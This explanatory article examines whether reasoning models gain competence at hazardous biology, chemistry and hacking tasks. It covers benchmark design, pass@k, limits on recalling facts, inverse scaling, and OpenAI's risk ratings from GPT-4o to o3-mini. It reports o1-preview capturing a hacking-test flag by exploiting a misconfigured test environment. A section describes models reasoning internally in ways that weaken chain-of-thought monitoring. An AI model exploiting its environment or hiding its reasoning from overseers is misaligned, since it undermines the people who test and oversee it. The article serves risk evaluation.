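# Whether test-time reasoning makes AI models more competent at hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking tasks

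## Reasoning models, chat models and the tasks at issue

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In this intermediate text, the model breaks a problem into steps, tries an approach, checks it and sometimes starts over. A chat model answers directly. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first reasoning model that outsiders tested widely, and most leading models are now reasoning models.

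By then companies and governments were already testing whether language models could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or break into computers. Much of the hard work in those fields consists of planning, designing a procedure and finding out why it failed, and longer reasoning might plausibly help with all of these. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) warned that if a user gets past their model's refusals, its better reasoning could make a dangerous plan more workable. This is hard to check because several changes to AI models arrived together under the name "reasoning", and because a model can score higher on a test while the danger to the public stays the same.

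### How a reasoning model differs from a chat model

Reasoning models and chat models both start from a base model, which has learned to predict text. A reasoning model then usually goes through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Guo and colleagues gave their base model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct final answers and for keeping its thinking separate from the answer. They put no constraint on the thinking itself. As training went on, the model's responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it began to verify its work and explore alternatives, though the team had not explicitly taught it to. The released DeepSeek-R1 went through further stages, partly to make its thinking readable.

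The line between the two kinds of model has since blurred, because many models now have a reasoning effort setting that controls how long they think. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a page of programming documentation, GPT-5.1 does no reasoning unless the user asks for it. It can therefore be a chat model or a reasoning model, depending on the setting. OpenAI lists settings from "none" to "max" in its current developer guide, but its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, does not accept "none", so an outside tester cannot switch off that model's thinking for comparison. Nor does a setting such as "high" stand for a fixed amount of thinking, because at any given level the models spend fewer tokens on easy tasks and more on hard ones.

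Thinking is one use of test-time compute, the computation a model performs while answering. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes serial use, where the model makes one long attempt and can notice and fix its mistakes, from parallel use, where it makes several shorter attempts, any of which may succeed. The distinction matters most for agents, which are models that work in a loop with tools, running a command, seeing the result and trying again. Testers normally give an agent a token budget, which caps how much text it may read and write on a task. If the success rate is still climbing when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on what the agent can do, so AISI wants testers to report a curve of scores against compute instead of one number.

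For parallel attempts the usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, give the standard estimate. If the model made $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them were correct, then the chance that a random draw of $k$ attempts contains at least one correct one is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

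and pass@k is the average of this over all tasks. Say a model solves a task in 2 of 10 attempts. Its pass@1 on that task is 20% and its pass@5 is 78%, with no change in the model. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses pass@10 for hacking tasks on the ground that real attackers get many tries. That seems fair for hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an attempt worked. A lab worker with ten suggested repairs for a failed experiment might need weeks to find the good one, so the same measure would flatter a model in biology.

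### Training, tokens and tools

Suppose a recent reasoning model beats an older chat model on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The newer model was trained differently, wrote thousands more tokens before it answered, and may have had a search engine or a programming shell that the older model lacked. To learn how reasoning affects hazardous abilities, researchers have to separate the effects of these differences, even though people credit the whole gain to "reasoning".

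Ma and colleagues separated the effect of reasoning training from the effect of the tokens a model generates while thinking. They used an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run or change, that had learned to reason by imitating text written by DeepSeek-R1. In half of their runs, they filled in the model's thinking section themselves, writing a single line to say that the thinking was over, and the model went straight to its solution. They also ran a chat model with the same architecture. On two sets of theorem-proving problems, skipping the thinking made almost no difference, and the reasoning model beat the chat model by a wide margin either way, so its advantage there came from the training. On the other five sets, which covered contest mathematics and programming, the reasoning model did worse on a single attempt when it could not think first, so the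 tokens mattered too, though the gap narrowed as the number of attempts grew.

The separation isn't perfect, because the model still wrote out a worked solution with its thinking section closed, using between a fifth and a half as many tokens as it did with the section open. None of the problems came from a laboratory.

Epoch AI, a research group, let the chat model GPT-4o spend as many tokens as o1-preview on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o improved but still fell well short of o1-preview. *Reasoning Model Evaluations*, a website that collects comparisons of o1 with earlier models, includes this result and warns that researchers tend to pick tasks where they expect o1 to do better. That warning applies less here because the comparison tested why o1-preview did better, not whether it did. OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), likewise separates the effects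 of training and thinking time. It reports that accuracy on contest mathematics rose with more reinforcement learning and, separately, with more time to think.

Tools can raise a model's score without any change to the model. Meta tested several models on questions whose answers were each found in one particular scientific paper, first from memory and then with a search tool loaded with those papers. Scores were much higher with the tool. The version of DeepSeek-R1 that Guo and colleagues describe could not use search engines or calculators, so tools cannot explain any of its gains. In newer systems, the effects of tools and reasoning are harder to separate. OpenAI says that its recent models can think between tool calls, so better reasoning may lead to a better search, which then informs further reasoning. An experimenter can still hold the tools fixed and vary the reasoning effort, but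 the result will measure the effect of reasoning with those tools.

### Competence, willingness, uplift and risk

Competence is how well a model does a task when it tries, while willingness is whether it agrees to try. Test scores mix the two because a model that declines a question usually gets no credit for it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, counts any response to a virology question that does not match the answer key as wrong and does not record refusals separately on that test, so a low score could mean that the model lacked the knowledge or that it refused to answer.

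Developers can get around this by testing internal versions of a model that are trained to be helpful even where the answer would be unsafe. OpenAI (2025) does this in the system card, or safety report, released with its reasoning model o3-mini, and calls these versions pre-mitigation models. Their scores are better evidence of competence than those of the post-mitigation model, which has safety training and is released to the public. Post-mitigation scores are more useful for judging what an ordinary user would encounter.

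Uplift is how much better people do with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. It depends on the person and their situation as much as on the model. Risk is a broader concept that covers the likelihood and scale of actual harm. It depends on how many people want to cause harm, what materials and hands-on skill they have, and what obstacles they face.

Contest mathematics can illustrate the difference between competence, willingness and uplift. Suppose a new model solves more of last year's problems from the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students, than its predecessor did. Its competence has increased but its willingness has not, because both models answer any mathematics question. A teacher who already has the official solutions gets no uplift from the new model, and nobody is in more danger than before. A student without the solutions may get real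 uplift from the same model.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model with a low score on their test of hazardous knowledge probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. But they say a high score does not mean a model is unsafe, since it may be unable to reason from separate facts to the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Reasoning models are supposed to have gained this ability, so a high score may deserve more concern in a reasoning model than in a chat model, but the knowledge test can't show whether it does.

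### The recurring tests

Developers' reports repeatedly use a handful of biology tests. Some mainly measure recall of facts. Others require the model to find the fault in a procedure that has gone wrong, which is closer to what a struggling experimenter needs. ProtocolQA belongs to a set of biology tests announced in *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) for FutureHouse, an organisation that aims to automate scientific research. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from the biosecurity group SecureBio. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous pathogens, worked with OpenAI on a test set about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down and usually learn by doing.

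| Test | What the model must do | Scoring | Mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple-choice | Read a lab protocol with an error in it and an account of the bad result, then pick the fix | One right option | Finding a fault |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | The same task, with no options to choose from | Short written answer | Finding a fault |
| BioLP-Bench | Spot the mistake that would make an experiment fail, and ignore harmless changes | Written answer, which another model grades | Finding a fault |
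| Virology Capabilities Test | Work out what went wrong in a virology experiment or what to do next, often from an image | Usually all-or-nothing: select every true statement from a list | Finding a fault, with a lot of practical knowledge |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge set | Answer questions that only people in the field, or people who have tried the protocol, would be likely to get right | Multiple choice | Recall of know-how, with some fault-finding |
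| WMDP | Answer questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security | One right option of four | Recall |

The last column is a judgement, because the line between recall and reasoning is not sharp. Meta lists VCT under "knowledge" in its overview but discusses it under "experimental design". SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that VCT excludes questions non-experts could answer by searching the web, which should limit simple look-up. But it also suggests that models may do well because the consensus of many experts is scattered through their training text. If so, a model could answer a troubleshooting question correctly largely from memory. Conversely, some of WMDP's security questions require reasoning, because the model must read program code and work out what it does.

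What a benchmark score means depends on how answers are scored. Blind guessing earns 25% on WMDP. VCT usually presents four to ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones and none of the false ones, so a coin flip on each statement succeeds between one time in 16 and one time in 1,024. This strictness also magnifies small improvements. A model that independently judged each of six statements correctly 90% of the time would get the whole question right 53% of the time. At 95% per statement, it would do so 74% of the time, so a five-point gain in judgement would raise its score by about twenty points. Human experts find the format hard too. When SecureBio had virologists answer questions in their own specialities, they averaged 22.1%, which is the score a model has to beat to be "better than experts" on this test.

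Rodriques himself points out that a model can rule out the unlikely options in a multiple-choice question and guess among the rest without being able to work out the answer. A model that thinks for longer has more room to do this, so a gain on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA could overstate the gain in troubleshooting ability. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions to require a short written answer, which it considers harder and more realistic, and had 19 scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience answer them for comparison. When results on the two versions differ, the open-ended version is the better measure of troubleshooting ability.

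Scores on benchmarks with the same name are not always comparable either. The original VCT had 322 questions, 221 with an image. Reflection AI used a July 2026 release with 279 questions and ran only the 107 that need no image, while OpenAI used a set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, each with one correct option. WMDP has shrunk as well, from the 4,157 questions Li and colleagues describe to 3,668 across the three parts listed in *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget hazardous knowledge. Comparisons between models are most reliable when one tester ran all of them on the same version. Even then, as Reflection AI notes of VCT, the result does not directly measure willingness to help with harm, success in a laboratory or uplift to a user.

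The standard hacking exercise is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system, such as a web application or an encrypted file, and recover a hidden string of text called the "flag". Models usually attempt CTFs as agents with ordinary hacking tools, and are scored on the share of flags they recover within a set number of attempts.

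## Why longer reasoning should help some tasks and not others

Longer reasoning should help a model with problems it can work out, but not with facts missing from its training text. For example, a model can calculate how far to dilute a stock solution from the numbers in the question, but it can name the brand of kit that tends to fail in a humid room only if its training text contained that fact in some form. Most of the biology, chemistry and hacking tests require both reasoning and knowledge, so the benefit of longer reasoning should depend on how much of each a test requires.

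### What written steps can do

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so if it has to answer at once, it has very little computation for a long calculation. Writing out its reasoning first lets it split the problem into easy steps and read intermediate results back from its own text. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, add that training can encourage a model to explore alternatives and backtrack, so it may recover from an early mistake.

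Tools help differently, by bringing in facts that the model did not have. An agent that runs a command and gets an error message learns something about the system, and longer reasoning gives it more chance to use that information. How much this helps depends on the feedback, and *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) lists the accuracy of feedback and the difficulty of the problem among the factors that determine how much extra computation improves a model's performance.

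Small improvements at each step add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and the steps fail independently of one another. At 90% and 97% reliability per step, the chances of finishing are

$$0.90^{20} \approx 0.12 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.97^{20} \approx 0.54.$$

Checking alone could produce an improvement of that size. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, notices three quarters of its mistakes and retries once after noticing one would get almost 97% of steps right. The same improvement matters less in a task with only five steps, where it raises the chance of finishing from 59% to 86%.

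If the task has one more step that succeeds 10% of the time whatever the model does, perhaps because it depends on manual skill, the chances of finishing fall to 1.2% and 5.4%. The better model is still about 4.5 times as likely to finish, but even flawless reasoning on the other 20 steps could not raise the chance above 10%. A benchmark that covered only those 20 steps would measure the increase from 12% to 54% but not the effect of the extra step.

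Whether a 5% chance of success is reassuring depends on how many people try. If a hundred groups attempted the task, about one would succeed with the weaker model and about five with the stronger one. The risk also depends on whether they can repeat the hard step. Ten independent tries would raise the chance of completing that step from 10% to 65%, though a hacker can retry more easily than a lab worker can. But mistakes are often not independent, because a model that is wrong about a fact may repeat the mistake every time it checks its work.

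Balachandran and colleagues compared four chat models with five reasoning models on eight kinds of task. Reasoning training improved performance on all eight, but by very different amounts. On puzzles that involve finding true-or-false values that satisfy many constraints at once, GPT-4o averaged 13% and o1 averaged 89%. On finding a meeting time that suits everyone, they scored 28% and 86%. The gap was smaller on graduate-level science questions (48% and 77%) and smaller still on questions about the relative positions of places on a map (66% and 84%). These comparisons combine the effects of training and thinking time, but the biggest gains came on tasks where a model has to keep track of many constraints. Gains also shrank as problems got harder. We would expect this on the hardest problems if errors compound, since a model that is 97% reliable at each step has only a 5% chance of completing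 100 steps.

On the science questions, all the reasoning models scored lower in chemistry and biology than in physics, despite using more tokens in those two subjects. Balachandran and colleagues take this as a sign that extra thinking does not benefit all fields equally. They may be right, but extra thinking could have helped just as much in chemistry and biology if those questions were harder for every model to begin with.

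The same team tested whether a chat model could catch up if it made five attempts and a perfect checker picked out any correct one. On the constraint puzzles, GPT-4o reached only 35% this way, far below o1's single-attempt average. On the science questions it reached 74%, close to the best reasoning model's 78%. The science score is less impressive than it looks because the questions have four options, so five random guesses would include the right one 76% of the time.

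### Facts that a model cannot work out

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) proves that thinking alone cannot supply a missing fact. The proof concerns "arbitrary facts", such as a person's birthday, that nobody could infer from general patterns. A question $c$ has $m$ candidate answers, and the correct answer $A$ is equally likely to be any of them. The answers to other questions give no hint.

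The trained model $\hat p$ stays fixed. A "compute-only" method may query it $k$ times and choose each query in the light of earlier responses, but it may not consult anything else. The queries and responses make up a transcript $T_k$, from which the method derives its final answer $\hat R$. One long chain of thought fits this description, and so does a majority vote over many short ones. For any such method,

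$$I(A;\hat R \mid c) \;\le\; I(A;T_k \mid c) \;\le\; I(A;\hat p \mid c).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Any information the transcript contains about the correct answer came from the model, which could only have got it from training. Each stage can lose some of this information but cannot add to it. Longer reasoning therefore cannot supply a fact the model never learned, just as extra exam time cannot help a student who never learned the date of a treaty.

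A standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate:

$$\Pr[\hat R \neq A \mid c] \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I(A;\hat p \mid c) + \log 2}{\log m}.$$

Choosing among 1,024 candidate answers takes 10 bits of information. A model with none of that information must be wrong at least 90% of the time, and a model with 4 bits must be wrong at least half the time. This bound is loose, since guessing among 1,024 candidates would be wrong 99.9% of the time. It is looser still for a four-option test like WMDP, where it allows a model with no information to be right half the time, although guessing would be right only 25% of the time. The bound also assumes that every option is equally plausible, which may not hold for multiple-choice questions. If it doesn't, reasoning can eliminate some of the options.

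Zhao and colleagues present their definition as a worst case, and a lot of troubleshooting in hazardous biology and chemistry isn't a matter of recalling arbitrary facts. A biologist who has never seen a particular failure can often reason from general principles to a likely cause. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes extra computation as often searching for a correct line of reasoning rather than using the model's inherent knowledge. The theorem doesn't prevent a model from finding such a line of reasoning where one exists.

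The theorem also does not apply once the model can look things up. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) counts tool calls as test-time compute, alongside reasoning steps and rounds of verification, but Zhao and colleagues' definition excludes any outside source. They call a task "information-limited" if the model has too little information about the answer, and "compute-limited" if it has enough but fails to extract or use it. More thinking should help only with compute-limited tasks.

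### The test on 14 models

Zhao and colleagues then tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without tools. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, which are about single facts such as the winner of an award, and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflect what people commonly want to know. They also used the 824 questions in FRAMES, which require the model to combine facts, for instance to name the Pink Floyd album that came out in the year Picasso died. They told most models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". Another model graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the team counted every incorrect answer as a hallucination.

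The team lengthened the thinking by using each model's effort setting or thinking-token budget, if it had one. For the remaining open-weight models, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking. This method comes from *s1* (2025), which reports that its own methods for lengthening thought eventually stop improving results.

For most models, accuracy hardly changed. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy stayed almost the same on all three sets. GPT-5 gained a few points on FRAMES between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. The main exceptions were two Gemini models, which improved by more than six points on SimpleQA as their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. At the smallest budget, they had often run out of tokens before they finished reasoning.

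Several models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, the hallucination rate of gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, rose by 25 percentage points between low and high effort, and 95% of its new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers at high effort, but in 93% of the cases where it avoided an earlier mistake on SimpleQA, it did so by declining to answer. In both cases, longer reasoning mostly changed whether the model attempted an answer.

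This willingness differs from the willingness to help with a dangerous request, but it can also distort a score. Suppose a model declines a fifth of the questions on a four-option test, and at higher effort it guesses at all of them. Its score rises by five points on average, although the model is no more capable. Zhao and colleagues recommend that testers report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, which would expose such a gain.

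They also read gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and found signs of confirmation bias. In one example, the model first suggested that a researcher had "maybe" won an honour in 2005, then made up supporting details and ended up fairly confident in the wrong year. They also report that, on SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. This comparison is weaker evidence than the example because the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared later in absolute terms.

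In a further experiment, GPT-5 mini answered 200 hard research questions from the BrowseComp-Plus set, with and without a search tool. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41% to 53% and halved the rate of wrong answers. Without search, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and produced more wrong answers. A model's poor recall of obscure facts therefore offers little protection against misuse if the model can find them online.

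None of this implies that a reasoning model is no better than a chat model at factual questions. When Zhao and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking at all, most models improved:

| Model | SimpleQA, no thinking | SimpleQA, some thinking | FRAMES, no thinking | FRAMES, some thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% | 41% | 15% | 65% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15% | 22% | 22% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 26% | 50% | 53% |
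| Qwen3-8B | 4% | 3% | 8% | 17% |

The thinking was short, averaging under 1,000 tokens in every case. GPT-5 improved partly because it was more willing to answer, since without thinking it attempted only a quarter of the FRAMES questions. Its answers also became more reliable. On SimpleQA, 45% of its attempts were correct without thinking and 74% with it. The model probably already contained many of these facts and needed a little thought to retrieve them. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, apparently did not contain the SimpleQA facts, but it could still combine the easier facts that FRAMES requires.

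Two experiments on the same knowledge test could therefore seem to conflict. Comparing a chat model with a reasoning model might show a large gain, while increasing the reasoning model's effort might show none. Both results would be correct, because most of the benefit comes from the first few hundred tokens of reasoning.

### When longer thinking makes answers worse

Longer reasoning can also make models less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which this happens. In the simplest ones, the model has to count two objects, and the answer is always two, but the question also contains irrelevant numbers or program code. In an example from a summary posted under the same title by Benton, Perez and aryopg (2025), the user has an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are particular varieties.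 The model has to say how many fruits there are.

Claude Opus 4 correctly answered almost all the questions that contained irrelevant numbers when it reasoned little or not at all, but only 85% to 90% of them when it reasoned at length. In its written reasoning, it would get distracted, consider the simple answer and then return to the irrelevant details. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and it improved with longer reasoning when the distraction was program code.

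Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In some runs they asked for a particular amount of thinking. In others they let the model choose, collected five responses to each question and compared the shorter with the longer. When DeepSeek-R1 chose the length, its accuracy on questions with five distractors fell from 70% to 30% as its responses got longer, but no such drop appeared when the researchers asked for a particular amount. This suggests that confusion may sometimes cause a long response, rather than result from it. Balachandran and colleagues also noticed that an unusually long response can indicate that a model is struggling. The result for Claude Opus 4 is stronger evidence that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, because its accuracy fell in both kinds of run.

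The problem also appeared outside counting tasks. When models had to predict a number from several features, longer reasoning made them rely less on sensible initial guesses and more on features that looked relevant but weren't, though a few worked examples largely corrected this. On logic puzzles with many linked clues, all the models had trouble staying focused.

But Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, and they found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. Their results show that inverse scaling can happen, but not how often it happens on ordinary work. It seems plausible in laboratory troubleshooting, because an account of a failed experiment usually contains many details unrelated to the failure. The protocols in BioLP-Bench even include deliberate but harmless changes. A model might therefore do best on such a test with moderate reasoning effort, at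 least if it has the same weakness as these models from 2025.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

A model's written text is becoming a less reliable measure of how much it reasons, though the argument so far has treated it as a fair one. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let overseers follow what a model is doing are weakening. One of its tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

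Much of a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought seems to come from its base model. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) found that models do this better when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text more accurately. Some changes to a model's architecture also help. Chat models and reasoning models both start from a base model, so a 2026 chat model may be able to immediately answer a question that a 2024 model needed a long chain of thought to answer.

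Experiments that switch off a model's written reasoning are therefore harder to interpret. If a new model scores as well without written reasoning as with a lot of it, the task may not need reasoning, or the model may be reasoning internally. Testers could try to tell which by running an older model on the same questions, since it would be less able to reason internally. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues holds either way, because a model cannot create missing facts by reasoning, whether internally or in writing.

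### What the tests should show

If this account is right, the effect of longer reasoning should differ between tasks roughly as follows. These predictions assume that the model and its tools stay the same and only the amount of reasoning changes.

| Kind of task | What mostly limits the model | Expected gain from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, such as working out a concentration | Keeping track of steps | Large |
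| Handling molecular structures written as text, as in the ChemIQ test | Keeping track of atoms and bonds | Large |
| Debugging or hacking with feedback | Using each result to choose the next attempt | Large, and continuing at high token budgets |
| Troubleshooting from a written account | Partly inference and partly know-how | Moderate, with a possible decline at the highest effort |
| Recall of obscure facts | Whether the model learned the fact | Small after the first few hundred tokens |
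| Hands-on know-how | Practice at the bench | Small |

If scores on obscure facts kept rising between low and high effort, with no search tool and with guesses counted separately, that would count against this account. So would flat scores on calculation, unless the model already solved nearly every problem or could do the sums without writing. If the account is right, scores on obscure facts should start to rise with effort once testers add a good search engine.

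Hands-on know-how is the hardest of these to test with written questions, because a model may reproduce answers from its training text. SecureBio suspects this happens with VCT. A reasoning model could therefore do well on a test of tacit knowledge but be of little use to someone who has never done the physical work. Finding out whether it helps such a person requires trials in which people attempt the physical task.

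## Developers' tests from GPT-4o to o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's safety reports from August 2024 to February 2025 document the first jump from chat models to reasoning models. They cover, in order, the chat model GPT-4o, the reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini, and GPT-4.5, a much larger chat model. All of these models are now far behind the best ones, and some of the tests have become too easy to be informative. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou et al., 2026) introduced a harder version of the LAB-Bench biology tests after models had nearly saturated parts of the original or overtaken human experts on them. The old scores still allow a rough comparison between making a model bigger and teaching it to reason, because OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest chat model, within a month of two reasoning systems and ran many of the same tests on all three.

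### From GPT-4o to o1-preview

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, from August 2024, gives baseline results for hacking. Given ten attempts at each of 172 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, GPT-4o solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at university level and 1% at professional level. It often began with a reasonable strategy and could correct mistakes in its code. But it often didn't switch strategies when the first one failed, and it sometimes missed the insight the task depended on.

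Training on long chains of thought should reduce these weaknesses. An anecdote about o1-preview, which came out a month later, is consistent with this. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* reports that the intended route to one flag was impossible, and the model got the flag through a misconfiguration in the test environment. OpenAI still rated the o1 family as low-risk for hacking, and a single incident can't show how often the model did this.

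For biology there are more numbers. Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, had noted in August that models did far worse than PhD-level researchers at finding faults in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's results for o1-preview appeared the next month, and Righetti, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set them beside human scores from other sources. (Open Philanthropy had funded two of the tests, ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios.)

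| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple-choice | 57% | 74.5% (final version 81%) | About 79%, with web search |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge set | 66.7% | 69.1% | Not published at the time |
| Cloning Scenarios, multiple-choice | 39.4% | 39.4% | About 60%, with specialised software |
| BioLP-Bench, written answers | 17% | 36% | 38% |

The BioLP-Bench scores come from that test's author and the other model scores from OpenAI, which mostly tested a nearly finished version of o1-preview.

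Three of the four rows fit the idea that reasoning helps with inference more than with recall. Both fault-finding scores rose a lot, while the tacit knowledge score rose by 2.4 points. Even that small gain may not be due to reasoning training. In August, OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o scored 69% on its tacit knowledge set using the consensus of ten attempts, so a chat model with some parallel compute had already reached o1-preview's score.

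The score on Cloning Scenarios didn't change at all, which is harder to explain. The test's questions describe experiments in which a biologist copies and joins pieces of DNA over several steps, and the model has to work out, for example, how long the final strand is. Experts take 10 to 60 minutes on each question. Longer reasoning should help a model keep track of so many pieces.

The measurement may be at fault. The set has only 41 questions, and four of the five results in OpenAI's chart were exactly 39.4%, which Righetti found suspicious. Getting 13 of 33 questions right gives 39.4%, so OpenAI may have used a subset of 33 questions. Each question would then be worth about three percentage points, which would make ties between models less surprising, and random variation could easily hide a real gain of ten points.

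It is also possible that o1-preview understood the experiments but mishandled the DNA sequences, which are long strings of letters that a model has to copy and cut exactly. Laurent and colleagues found this weakness in much newer models on their own cloning and sequence tasks. Access to tools, probably code execution, raised those models' scores substantially. Human experts had DNA software for Cloning Scenarios and o1-preview did not, but when the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models such software in a pilot study, it saw no clear effect on this test. Models have since passed the human score on Cloning Scenarios, so the limitation was temporary, whatever its cause.

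Scores on BioLP-Bench can double without any reasoning training, so the doubling on that test may be less impressive than it looks in the table. GPT-4o scored 17%, more than double the 7% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model from Anthropic, although the two were within about five points of each other on ProtocolQA. Two tests meant to measure fault-finding can therefore give different results about which models are close.

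### Why the rating went from low to medium

OpenAI rated GPT-4o as low-risk for biological threats and o1-preview as medium-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a low-risk model was about as useful for making such weapons as textbooks and search engines. A medium-risk model gave experts meaningfully better help with creating a known threat. A high-risk model gave that kind of help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate course, or enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. OpenAI called these thresholds speculative, but it had committed not to release a model that remained high-risk after safeguards.

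OpenAI therefore based the move to medium on the model's usefulness to experts. It reported that o1-preview, unlike GPT-4o, was significantly more useful than a web search to trained experts planning how to reproduce a known biological threat. It considered the danger limited because such people already know a great deal. None of the four tests in the table above measures usefulness to experts, so their scores are not evidence for or against the medium rating.

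For its o3-mini report, OpenAI asked 46 biologists to compare models' answers with human experts' answers drawn from the highest-scoring ones in an earlier study. The biologists preferred the pre-mitigation o3-mini to both the human experts and the pre-mitigation o1 for accuracy, clarity and ease of carrying out the procedure. Seven other biologists used o3-mini for a week while answering long questions about biological threats. All of them found it significantly useful beyond what the internet offered, though it sometimes made up details. This is decent evidence that reasoning models helped experts with written planning, but the judges rated procedures on paper, and a procedure that looks easy to carry out may still fail in a laboratory.

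The evidence that GPT-4o fell below the medium threshold is weaker. On OpenAI's written questions about biological threats, novices scored 20% to 30% with the internet alone and 50% to 70% with GPT-4o. A forum post about the *GPT-4o System Card* pointed out that OpenAI's chart showed a clear boost that the accompanying text did not mention. The change in rating from one model to the next probably overstates the jump in capability.

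OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* drops both labels and keeps only the levels High and Critical. In 2025, the company began treating new models as High in biology.

### When a low score rules out a danger

OpenAI also had to argue that o1-preview was not high-risk. It said that creating a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that models cannot replace. It was preparing a practical laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but released o1-preview before that was finished and used ProtocolQA, the tacit knowledge set and Cloning Scenarios as stand-ins.

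Righetti proposed that a stand-in could support such a claim if it is clearly easier than the real task, which here is coaching a novice through laboratory work, and the model clearly fails it. Failing a test that is harder than the real task shows little. A high score does not prove danger. Li and colleagues say the same of WMDP, and Righetti had complained in August that all such tests have this limitation.

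ProtocolQA meets the condition about difficulty fairly well. It is multiple-choice and covers basic molecular biology, so a model that could coach a novice should do well on it, and a low score would suggest that a model can't. But the final version of o1-preview scored 81%, about level with experts who could search the web.

It is unclear whether the tacit knowledge set meets either condition. Neither OpenAI nor Gryphon had released sample questions, so outsiders couldn't judge how hard it was, and OpenAI gave no human score. Righetti suggested that o1-preview's 69% might already be as good as an expert's score. OpenAI later published two baselines that partly settle this. The experts' consensus answers scored 80%, and a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. On those figures, o1-preview did not clearly fail, since it beat roughly four in five individual experts but scored below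 the experts' consensus.

On Cloning Scenarios, o1-preview did fall well short of the experts, scoring halfway between their 60% and the 20% expected from guessing. But the test is so difficult that a model could fail it and still coach a beginner well. FutureHouse built it to find out whether models could help professional biologists with new research, and some biological threats involve no cloning. OpenAI did not report a BioLP-Bench score for o1-preview, but the model's 36% would not have supported the company's case either, since it is nearly the experts' score.

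So no test met both conditions. Righetti did not conclude that o1-preview was dangerous, only that the published results couldn't show that it wasn't. That seems right for September 2024. A few months later OpenAI had a better test, the open-ended version of ProtocolQA described earlier. OpenAI found that o3-mini scored 23% on it, and that o1 and o1-preview did about as well. The median expert scored 42% and the experts' consensus answers 54%. A model that had matched experts on multiple-choice questions therefore managed only about half the median expert's score when it had to name the fix itself. The test uses common protocols with egregious errors, so it is plausibly easier than coaching a novice, and the models clearly failed it.

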